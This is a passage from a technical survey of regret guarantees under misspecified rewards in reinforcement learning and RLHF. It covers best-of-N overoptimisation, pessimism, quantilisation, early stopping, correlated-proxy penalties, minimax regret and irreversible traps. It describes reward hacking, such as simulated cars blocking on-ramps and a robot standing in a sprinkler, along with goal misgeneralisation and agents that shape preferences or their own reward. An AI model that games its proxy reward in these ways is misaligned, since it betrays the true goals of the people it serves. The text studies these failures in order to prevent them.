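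The comparisons can also be sound but the class of reward functions too narrow, as when the homework service fitted a straight line to reply length. If teachers follow the latent rewards of 2, 1 and 0 but the service assumes that reward is proportional to length, the best fit is about −0.43 per unit of length when each pair is compared equally often. The service again chooses the hint and now loses 1 per question.

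### KL-regret and its benchmark

Since RLHF optimises a penalised reward, some recent papers measure regret on that reward. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this KL-regret. Its benchmark is $\pi_\lambda$, not the policy with the highest unpenalised reward. By the identity above, a policy $\pi$ has a KL-regret of $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$ per round.

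The homework service's original reward for a reply is the chance that a pupil later solves a similar problem: 0.7 for the method, 0.5 for a hint and 0.2 for the finished answer. Suppose the reference policy gives these replies with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and $\lambda=0.2$. The benchmark $\pi_\lambda$ then gives them with probabilities 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, for an expected reward of 0.579. A learner with zero KL-regret therefore still has a regret of 0.121 per question on the original reward, or about 121,000 over a million questions. Always explaining the method has no regret on that reward, but its KL-regret is 0.113 per question.

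KL-regret still limits ordinary regret if one adds a term for the change of benchmark. The penalised objective of $\pi_\lambda$ is at least that of always giving the best response $a^*$, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}_r(T)\;\le\;\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{KL}}(T)+T\lambda\ln\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^*)}.$$

In the example, the added term is 0.32 per question. It shrinks as $\lambda$ decreases, but a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference policy, where a proxy may be less reliable.

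Hong and colleagues study what happens when the learner's class $\mathcal R$ doesn't contain the reward but has a member within $\zeta$ of it everywhere. Their algorithm fits a reward by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty and for $\zeta$, and samples from the policy that is optimal for this optimistic estimate under the KL penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its KL-regret over $T$ rounds is of order

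$$\frac1\lambda\left[d\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal R|\,T}{\delta}+T\zeta^2\right],$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the class. In MDPs with episodes of $H$ steps, the corresponding expression is $\frac1\lambda\big[H^2d+H^3T\zeta^2\big]$, up to logarithmic factors.

The misspecification term is quadratic in $\zeta$, while the earlier bounds on ordinary regret were linear in the model error. A small error in the reward shifts the policy slightly, and because the penalised objective is nearly flat around its maximum, the loss grows with the square of that shift. With $\zeta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.2$, this term is only 500 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

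The advantage disappears when regret is converted back to the reward itself. The two linear terms are then $\zeta^2/\lambda$ and $\lambda\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^*))$ per round, and the best choice of $\lambda$ makes their sum $2\zeta\sqrt{\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^*))}$, which is again linear in $\zeta$. For the homework service, the sum is about 0.025 per question, or 25,000 over a million questions.

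The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows $\zeta$. If it doesn't, Hong and colleagues suggest running versions of the algorithm with different values of $\zeta$. The algorithm observes the reward itself plus random noise, not comparisons, so the result covers model misspecification but not a latent reward that differs from the true one. Hong and colleagues leave comparisons and heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large errors are relatively common, to future work.

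### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the highest-scoring one. It has no explicit penalty, but a small $N$ keeps it close to the reference policy. A response can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ draws, so its probability is at most $N$ times its reference probability. The coverage coefficient is therefore at most $N$, and the expected error on the chosen response is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$.

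Suppose 99% of a model's responses are sound, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are worthless, but the reward model scores them between 0.9 and 1. Regret is measured against a reward of 0.9.

| $N$ | Win rate under the reward model | Chance of a worthless response | True reward | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
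| 10 | 90.9% | 9.6% | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 63.4% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 0.01 | 0.89 |

Any reward model that avoids ties, whether good or bad, would produce the same win rates, because they depend only on how that same model ranks the responses. If the responses were compared by their true reward instead, the one chosen from 500 would lose to a random one about 98% of the time.

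Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $N$ is large enough for the comparator's coverage, then

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\text{best-of-}N)\;\lesssim\;\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The $1/N$ term reflects the risk that none of the draws is as good as the comparator's response, and $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ reflects the reward model's errors. If we ignore constants and set $C^{\pi^*}=16$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum is about 0.84 for $N=100$, 0.38 for $N=400$, 0.39 for $N=1{,}000$ and 1.01 for $N=10{,}000$.

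With the best choice of $N$, the bound is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and on some problems best-of-$N$ can't do better. Any method that samples responses and scores them with the reward model has, on some problems, a regret of at least $\frac14\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$, which is 0.01 in this example. But best-of-$N$ comes close to the optimal rate if $\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$ is never much larger than its average under $\pi^*$, as when every response is either right or wrong.

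Huang and colleagues close the gap with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which applies the chi-squared penalty without retraining the model. It draws $N$ responses to estimate the cutoff $b$, then draws new ones and accepts each with a probability proportional to $\max\{\hat r(a)-b,\,0\}$. The regret is of order

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}+\lambda C^{\pi^*}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\lambda},$$

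and choosing $\lambda=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ makes it match the lower bound up to a constant. The bound holds for all sufficiently large $N$, because $N$ no longer determines how strongly the algorithm optimises. In the example with worthless responses and $\lambda=0.05$, the ideal chi-squared policy gives a worthless response 6.8% of the time and earns about 0.75, however many responses are available. The best KL-penalised policy earns about 0.70.

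Setting the algorithm's $\lambda$ optimally requires both $\varepsilon$ and $C^{\pi^*}$, and in practice neither is known exactly. Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics problems with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model alone, while the new algorithm raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-$N$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new algorithm raised it by 12.4%. The comparison gives the new algorithm an advantage because the researchers used its best $\lambda$ but didn't tune $N$ for best-of-$N$.

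*Privacy Without Regret* adds random noise to the scores before choosing the best response. The noise is meant to protect the people whose comparisons trained the reward model, by limiting how much any one person's data can change the output. With Gumbel noise of scale $\lambda$, the chosen response follows the KL-penalised policy $\pi_\lambda$ as $N$ grows, so the noise also limits overoptimisation.

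If the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution, this private version of best-of-$N$ has a regret of at most about $3\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$ with the best noise level and very many responses. Privacy does not increase this bound as long as it requires no more noise than the best level. The assumption about errors matters because Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that KL penalties can fail to achieve this rate when errors are arbitrary. A normal distribution rules out cases like the one in the table, where errors are zero for 99% of responses and close to 1 for the rest.

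The private version also needs exponentially more responses as the noise shrinks. A second algorithm in the paper avoids this by adding noise to the chi-squared method instead. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}(\varepsilon^2+s)}$ for rewards between 0 and 1, where $s$ is the scale of the noise, so stronger privacy raises the bound just as a less accurate reward model does.

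## How to limit optimisation of a proxy, and what is then guaranteed

A chi-squared penalty limits the damage from responses the proxy overvalues by keeping a language model near its reference policy. Other methods lower the scores of uncertain options, choose at random among good ones, or stop training early. Each needs some prior knowledge of the proxy's errors or of a safe base policy, and each gives up some reward.

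### Pessimism

Suppose that a designer has an estimate $\hat f(x)$ of each option's true value $f(x)$, and a limit $u(x)$ on the error of that estimate. A pessimistic algorithm picks the option $\hat x$ with the highest lower limit, $\hat f(x)-u(x)$. No option's lower limit exceeds its true value, so for every option $x$,

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\; f(x^*)-\big[\hat f(\hat x)-u(\hat x)\big]\;\le\; f(x^*)-\big[\hat f(x)-u(x)\big]\;\le\;\big[f(x^*)-f(x)\big]+2u(x).$$

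The loss is therefore small if at least one good option has a small error limit. This bound doesn't include the largest overestimate, which dominated the bound in Theorem 1 of Buckman and colleagues.

Buckman and colleagues prove a version for policies that an algorithm learns from recorded data. The algorithm subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the uncertainty, and with high probability its regret is at most

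$$\min_\pi\Big(\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]+(1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\Big)+(1-\alpha)\max_\pi u(\pi).$$

With $\alpha=0$, the data have to be informative about every policy. With $\alpha=1$, they need to be informative about only one good policy, but the penalty on that policy is larger. The best $\alpha$ is usually in between.

For the homework service, the clicks give estimates of 0.6 for explaining the method, 0.55 for a hint and 0.8 for the finished answer. Suppose we know these are within 0.15, 0.15 and 0.6 of the true means. The lower limits are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20, so the service explains the method, which is the best choice. The bound on the loss is 0.3, compared with 0.75 for $\alpha=0$.

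That 0.6 is hard to find. In Buckman and colleagues' setting, uncertainty comes only from having limited data. After a million clicks on finished answers, the standard error of their click rate would be about 0.0004, and subtracting a penalty of that size would change nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers rewards where value estimates or human annotators disagree, but it has to assume that this disagreement limits the proxy's error, and pupils who all like finished answers don't disagree.

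A simpler form of pessimism penalises a policy for differing from the behaviour in the data. Buckman and colleagues show that many existing algorithms resemble this form and that its guarantee is looser. This form may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data, and their version purely imitates the data once $\alpha\ge 1-\gamma$, or $\alpha\ge 0.01$ when $\gamma=0.99$. Imitation works poorly if the data contain a few expert runs and many random ones. Penalising uncertainty instead lets the algorithm keep following the experts.

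### Quantilisation

A quantiliser needs no estimate of the proxy's error, but it needs a base policy that rarely causes serious harm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her example of the problem it addresses is an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

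A quantiliser ranks all actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability. If the base policy takes action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantiliser goes down the ranking and gives each action probability $D(a)/q$ until the total reaches 1, so the last action may get less. With $q=1$ the quantiliser is the base policy, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that the base policy sometimes takes.

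Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm from action $a$, which the proxy may ignore completely. The quantiliser's probabilities satisfy $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base policy, whatever the harm is. No other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected proxy reward. If a policy took some action $a$ with probability above $D(a)/q$, its expected harm would exceed the bound when only that action is harmful. Within this limit, the quantiliser puts as much probability as possible on the highest-ranked actions.

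Suppose the profits of human traders' plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of \$10,000, and one plan in 10 million causes a crash costing \$1 billion. The expected harm per plan is \$100. A maximiser will choose the most profitable plan even if it causes a crash.

| $q$ | Expected extra profit | Most expected harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 0.1 | 17,550 | 1,000 | 16,550 |
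| 0.03 | 22,680 | 3,333 | 19,347 |
| 0.01 | 26,650 | 10,000 | 16,650 |
| 0.001 | 33,670 | 100,000 | −66,330 |

The best $q$ is close to 0.03, but finding it requires estimating the base policy's expected harm. This is difficult when disasters are rare, because a record of 100,000 plans would probably contain no crash.

Quantilisation also gives little protection against harms that the base policy causes often. Suppose the homework service's base policy is its earlier reference policy, with probabilities of 0.2 for the method, 0.3 for a hint and 0.5 for the finished answer. With $q=0.5$, the top half by clicks consists entirely of finished answers. If harm is the shortfall from the best reply, expected harm rises from 0.31 under the base policy to 0.5, which is still within the guaranteed limit of 0.62.

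In a long task, if an agent quantilises each of ten successive decisions with $q=0.1$, a harmful sequence can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base policy. The increase is guaranteed to be at most a factor of 10 only if the agent ranks and samples complete plans. It then needs about $1/q$ samples to find a plan in the top fraction $q$.

### When to stop optimising

Early stopping limits how far training optimises the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope of occupancy measures to explain why true return often rises at first and then falls. Suppose training moves the occupancy measure in the direction in which proxy return increases fastest. If this direction is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, both returns increase while the path is inside the polytope. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn along the face. If the new direction is more than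 90° from the true reward, true return falls while proxy return is still rising.

To detect this turn, the designer needs only a limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards, measured after removing the parts that give every policy the same return. Let $\hat m$ be the length of the proxy's remaining part. If a step makes an angle $\phi$ with the proxy's direction, proxy return rises by $\hat m\cos\phi$ per unit of distance. The true reward could be at an angle of up to $\phi+\theta$ from the step. It can therefore decrease exactly when $\phi+\theta>90°$, or equivalently when $\cos\phi<\sin\theta$. This gives the stopping rule: end training before the first step for which

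$$\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\hat R}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\hat m\sin\theta.$$

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this ratio never rises along a path of steepest ascent. On such a path, the rule finds the policy with the highest worst-case true return over all true rewards of a given size within the angle $\theta$.

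A small example is the homework service with a fourth option, a blank reply worth 0 under both rewards. The angle between the two rewards is about 57°, and $\hat m\sin\theta$ is 0.50. Training starts from a random choice among the four replies.

| Step | Gain in clicks per unit distance | Clicks afterwards | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Blank replies disappear | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
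| Hints disappear | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Only finished answers remain | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The rule stops training after the first step, just before true reward starts to fall. If the designer had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would have been 0.10 and training would have continued to the end. Karwowski and colleagues warn that the rule can give no protection in this case. A limit on the angle that is too large is safe but wasteful. For instance, if clicks were an accurate measure of learning, stopping after the first step would give up 0.13 per question.

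Experiments in small gridworlds, tree-shaped environments and random MDPs with up to 512 states measured how often further optimisation of a proxy lowers true return. For each generated environment, two rewards were drawn at random. One served as the true reward, and blending the two gave ten proxies at different distances from it. True return fell under further optimisation in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. This frequency depends on how the environments and rewards were sampled, so it doesn't predict how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

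The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The true rewards were known in these experiments, so the angles could be computed. A designer would have to estimate the angle from expert judgements of true reward or from how the proxy was learned. The method also needs occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

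The guarantee compares the chosen policy with others on the same path. Karwowski and colleagues also bound that policy's regret against the truly best policy, but in the homework example the bound allows a loss of 0.67 out of a possible 0.7. They describe a second method that searches all policies, not just those on one path, for the one with the best worst case. It penalises the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy's direction, and the penalty grows with $\tan\theta$.

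### Proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy

An angle between two rewards depends on all states and actions, including ones that nobody had in mind when choosing the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for familiar behaviour. Average speed, for instance, is a good indicator of short commutes when people drive normally. They define an $r$-correlated proxy as one whose correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the optimised cars blocked motorway on-ramps, which raised the average speed but left the cars on the ramps waiting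 indefinitely.

Let $P$ be the policy's improvement in proxy return over the base policy, and $G$ its improvement in true return. Both are averages per step, in units of the reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, without the factor of ½ in the earlier definition. If the policy visits only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits, then

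$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

To prove the bound, we standardise both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract $r$ times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy. The difference has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise its mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Its new mean is $P-rG$, so $P-rG\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the bound.

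Training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ therefore maximises a lower bound on true improvement. The bound is zero for the base policy, so the policy that maximises it is at least as good as the base policy. It may not be better, since on some problems no policy has a positive bound.

Suppose the homework service's base policy explains the method 30% of the time, gives a hint 30% of the time, sends a blank reply 30% of the time and gives the finished answer 10% of the time. Clicks and learning then have a correlation of 0.77. If the service only stops sending blank replies, the theorem guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.08, and it actually rises by 0.16. If the service always gives the finished answer, the theorem guarantees that true reward falls by at most 0.23, and it actually falls by 0.18. With the other base policy above, which gives the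 finished answer half the time, the correlation is negative, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments:

- In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewards average speed and the true reward is based on commute time.
- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions.
- In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
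- For a language model, the proxy is a small reward model and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
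|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in every experiment, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Penalising differences in actions, as RLHF usually does, achieved almost nothing in the pandemic and glucose simulations. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties based only on action distributions can almost never guarantee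 a limit like the one above. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

These results are for the best penalty strength in each environment, which the researchers chose by looking at the true return, something a designer can't do. The strength suggested by the theorem depends on $r$, and estimating $r$ takes at least a sample of true rewards under the base policy. The agent also has to estimate how often it visits each state compared with the base policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network for this.

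Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the lower limit with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy. In the same notation, their guarantee is

$$G\;\ge\; rP-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}.$$

The term $-P^2$ appears because part of the change in behaviour is in the direction of the proxy, and the correlation already determines how that part affects true reward. For the service that stops sending blank replies, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.08 to 0.11.

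On the same five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method and competitive true returns. Some of the gain came from better estimation. The earlier implementation trained its second network too little, so policies still visited states that the base policy never reaches, and training that network for longer improved the earlier method too. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did best when the assumption held, but lost its advantage when the true reward involved other features.

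Liu and colleagues chose $r$ without using the true reward, by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return. This gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But the guarantee can fail if the actual correlation is lower than the chosen value, and this method doesn't estimate the actual correlation.

### Better than the base policy, or close to the best policy

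The four methods compare their result with different benchmarks.

| Method | Benchmark for the guarantee | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | the best policy | a valid error limit for every option |
| Quantilisation | the base policy's expected harm, multiplied by $1/q$ | a base policy with very low expected harm |
| Early stopping | the starting policy and the rest of the training path | the largest possible angle between the rewards |
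| Occupancy penalty | the base policy | a correlation, and a base policy that covers the new behaviour |

A guarantee that a policy is no worse than the base policy can still allow large regret. In the last homework example, the base policy has a true reward of 0.38 and the best policy has 0.7, so a policy that meets this guarantee may have a regret of 0.32. A guarantee that regret is at most 0.4 allows a true reward of 0.3, which is worse than keeping the base policy.

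Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that results in alignment theory can't distinguish a beneficial outcome from a harmful one when they measure performance against the optimum. They propose comparing the outcome of deploying an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. A base policy of ordinary human behaviour may come close to this baseline. A language model before reinforcement learning is a different baseline, because deploying that model could itself be harmful.

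### Maximin reward and minimax regret

Early stopping and the method of Liu and colleagues both maximise the lowest possible true return, a criterion called maximin. One alternative, minimax regret, minimises the largest possible regret and can recommend different actions.

| | First possible reward | Second possible reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
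| Option B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Maximin picks B, since B never earns less than 0.3. Minimax regret picks A, because choosing A loses only 0.3 if the second reward is the true one, while choosing B loses 0.4 if the first is. An agent that can randomise can limit its expected regret to about 0.17 in both cases by choosing A with probability 4/7.

Adding a constant to one of the possible reward functions can change which option maximin picks, even though it doesn't change which option is better under that function. For example, adding 1 to both entries in the second column leaves the regrets unchanged, but A's lowest reward is then 1.0 and B's is 0.6, so maximin switches to A. This matters for rewards learned from comparisons, which don't determine the constant. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every possible reward function the same mean under the base policy.

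A different weakness of minimax regret is that its choice between two options can depend on a third. Suppose we add an option that earns 0 under the first reward and 0.9 under the second. The largest regret is now 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.0 for the new option, so minimax regret switches from A to B, even though the new option is the worst of the three by this criterion.

### Minimax regret against goal misgeneralisation

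Even an agent trained on the true reward can learn to pursue a different goal if the two rarely conflict during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, the mouse may learn to go to that corner rather than to the cheese.

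Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average return by at most 0.01, so training that tolerates a shortfall of that size may produce it. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment, this mouse will usually fail.

Training for minimax regret uses an adversary that selects the mazes in which the agent's regret is largest. An agent that can see the whole maze could in principle have zero regret in every maze. So if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze and in any mixture of mazes after deployment. Maximin return gives no such guarantee, because if the cheese is unreachable in one maze, every policy has a lowest return of 0, and good and bad policies score the same.

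In three simulated environments, ordinary training misgeneralised unless the two goals conflicted in about 10% of the training levels in two environments, or 1% in the third. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods tested generalised correctly when the goals conflicted in 1% of training levels. The strongest method edited levels to create new ones and used the exact best return for each level. It was robust in all three environments, even when the goals conflicted in one training level in 100,000.

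The best possible return is rarely known exactly, and estimating it from the agent's own past performance failed in an environment with keys and chests. The agent seldom achieved a high return in the critical levels, so the adversary underestimated the best possible return there, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the training reward is reliable in the levels where the goals conflict. If the mouse were rewarded for reaching the corner, the adversary would look for mazes in which it fails to do so. Minimax regret can correct for situations being rare in the training data, but not for a misspecified reward.

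### Minimax regret for human feedback

For a misspecified reward, the worst case has to cover different possible rewards as well as different situations. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for language models. For each prompt, they consider all true rewards whose absolute differences from the learned reward $\hat r$ add up to at most $\delta$ over the possible responses. The largest possible regret of a policy $\pi$ is then

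$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

In the worst case, the true reward of a single response is $\delta$ higher than its learned reward, and that response is one with a high learned reward that the policy seldom gives. The best policy therefore gives some probability to responses that score nearly as well as the top one. As $\delta$ grows, it also gives probability to lower-scoring responses, and it eventually approaches a uniform choice.

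The differences between clicks and true reward add up to 0.75 across the homework service's three replies. With $\delta=0.75$, the criteria give the following policies.

| | Method, hint, answer | Largest regret | Lowest reward | Actual true reward | Reward if clicks were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most clicks | 0, 0, 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Minimax regret | 0.27, 0.20, 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
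| Maximin | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The proxy's ranking has no effect under maximin here, while minimax regret still favours the reply with the most clicks. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage of minimax regret, since maximin can be too pessimistic when the proxy ranks responses well. But the homework service's proxy ranks the worst reply first, so maximin gives a better result in this case.

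In practice, nobody can list all the responses a language model might give, so Wang and colleagues estimate the correction from a small sample of responses and add it to the learned reward as a bonus. They increase $\delta$ as the model moves away from its reference policy, because the learned reward is likely to become less accurate. The designer has to choose the starting value of $\delta$ and how fast it increases.

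A test of the method used a separate "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. The method's gold reward peaked at 1.43 during training, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods, GRPO and PPO, and 0.79 for the maximin version. Finding these peaks requires access to the gold reward. The exact formula also assumes that the model's response probabilities can be set separately for every prompt, so it doesn't give a regret bound for the trained network.

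## When actions cause irreversible harm or change the reward

An agent with the right reward function can still do lasting damage while it learns, and some definitions of regret don't count that damage. An agent may also change a person's preferences or its own reward signal, and then it is unclear which reward function to use when measuring regret.

### Policy regret

Ordinary (external) regret compares an agent with a benchmark in situations that the agent's own actions produced. Suppose one reader visits the news site 1,000 times. As before, a report leaves the reader fresh and a teaser leaves them weary. A fresh reader clicks a report with probability 0.5 and a teaser with probability 0.9, and a weary reader clicks a report with probability 0.3. The only change is that a weary reader now clicks a teaser with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. Clicks are the true reward here, so the example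 contains no proxy error.

A site that always shows teasers earns 0.9 + 999 × 0.4 = 400.5 clicks. Reports shown to the same reader in the same moods would have earned only 300.2, so the site's ordinary regret is 0. But if the site had shown reports from the start, the reader would have stayed fresh and the site would have earned 500 clicks.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to capture this loss. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$, which may depend on all earlier actions. With the best single action $y$ as the benchmark, ordinary regret is

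$$\max_y\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right],$$

and policy regret is

$$\max_y\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y,\dots,y)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right].$$

Ordinary regret evaluates the benchmark's action $y$ as if the environment were still reacting to the agent's past actions, whereas policy regret evaluates the benchmark with the environment reacting to the benchmark's own actions.

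| | Clicks | Best single item, same moods | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always teaser | 400.5 | 400.5 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Always report | 500 | 900 | 400 | 0 |

Ordinary regret ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and every algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret has linear policy regret here. In either mood, a teaser gets at least 0.1 more clicks than a report, so each report adds at least 0.1 to ordinary regret. If that regret is sublinear, the number of reports $n$ is sublinear too. The reader is then fresh on at most $n+1$ visits, so the site gets at most $0.4T + 0.5(n+1)$ clicks, whereas always showing reports would have gotten $0.5T$.

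An agent can lower its ordinary (external) regret by reducing the rewards of the alternatives it is compared with. Arora and colleagues describe an action after which the environment gives every action the worst possible reward. An agent that repeats this action has almost no external regret, because every alternative would then earn the same reward. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the agent.

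Arora and colleagues offer a remedy for cases where the past matters only briefly. An ordinary bandit algorithm picks an action, the agent repeats it for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, and the algorithm then sees only the batch's average reward. If rewards depend on the current action and at most $m$ earlier ones, and the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, then for $\tau > m$ policy regret is at most

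$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

On the news site, $m$ is 1. A batch of 74 teasers reaches a fresh reader at most once, so it averages about 0.4 clicks per visit, while a batch of reports averages about 0.5. The batch averages therefore rank reports above teasers, which is the ranking that matters in the long run. For EXP3 and a million visits, batches of about this size give the smallest regret bound, roughly 40,400 clicks. Always showing teasers would lose about 100,000 clicks. The general regret rate for EXP3 rises from order $\sqrt T$ to order $T^{2/3}$.

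### Why traps rule out sublinear regret

No batch length is enough if a single action has permanent effects. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments to show that traps make sublinear regret impossible without further assumptions.

Suppose a robot runs a plant and must open one of two valves, $a$ or $b$, in each round. It earns a reward of 1 in every round that begins with the plant working. In world 1, valve $a$ is harmless and valve $b$ permanently floods the plant. In world 2, the valves' effects are swapped. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot opens $a$ in the first round. The robot has no information yet about which world it is in, so $p$ is the same in both.

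If the robot opens the fatal valve first, it earns 1 in total, while the best policy earns $T$. Its expected regret is therefore at least

$$(1-p)(T-1)\ \text{ in world 1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(T-1)\ \text{ in world 2}.$$

These add up to $T-1$, so in at least one world regret is $(T-1)/2$ or more.

The robot gets accurate and complete feedback in these two worlds, unlike in the earlier pair, where the feedback was the same in both. It learns which world it is in after one action, but it can't use that knowledge if the action was fatal.

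Standard theorems avoid this result by adding assumptions. If engineers restore the plant every $H$ rounds, the robot loses at most $H-1$ in the first episode and nothing afterwards. If the robot can drain a flooded plant within $D$ rounds, it loses about $D$ per mistake. Other theorems restart the benchmark from the agent's current state, as in the earlier definition for discounted MDPs, so the robot has no further regret once the plant has flooded.

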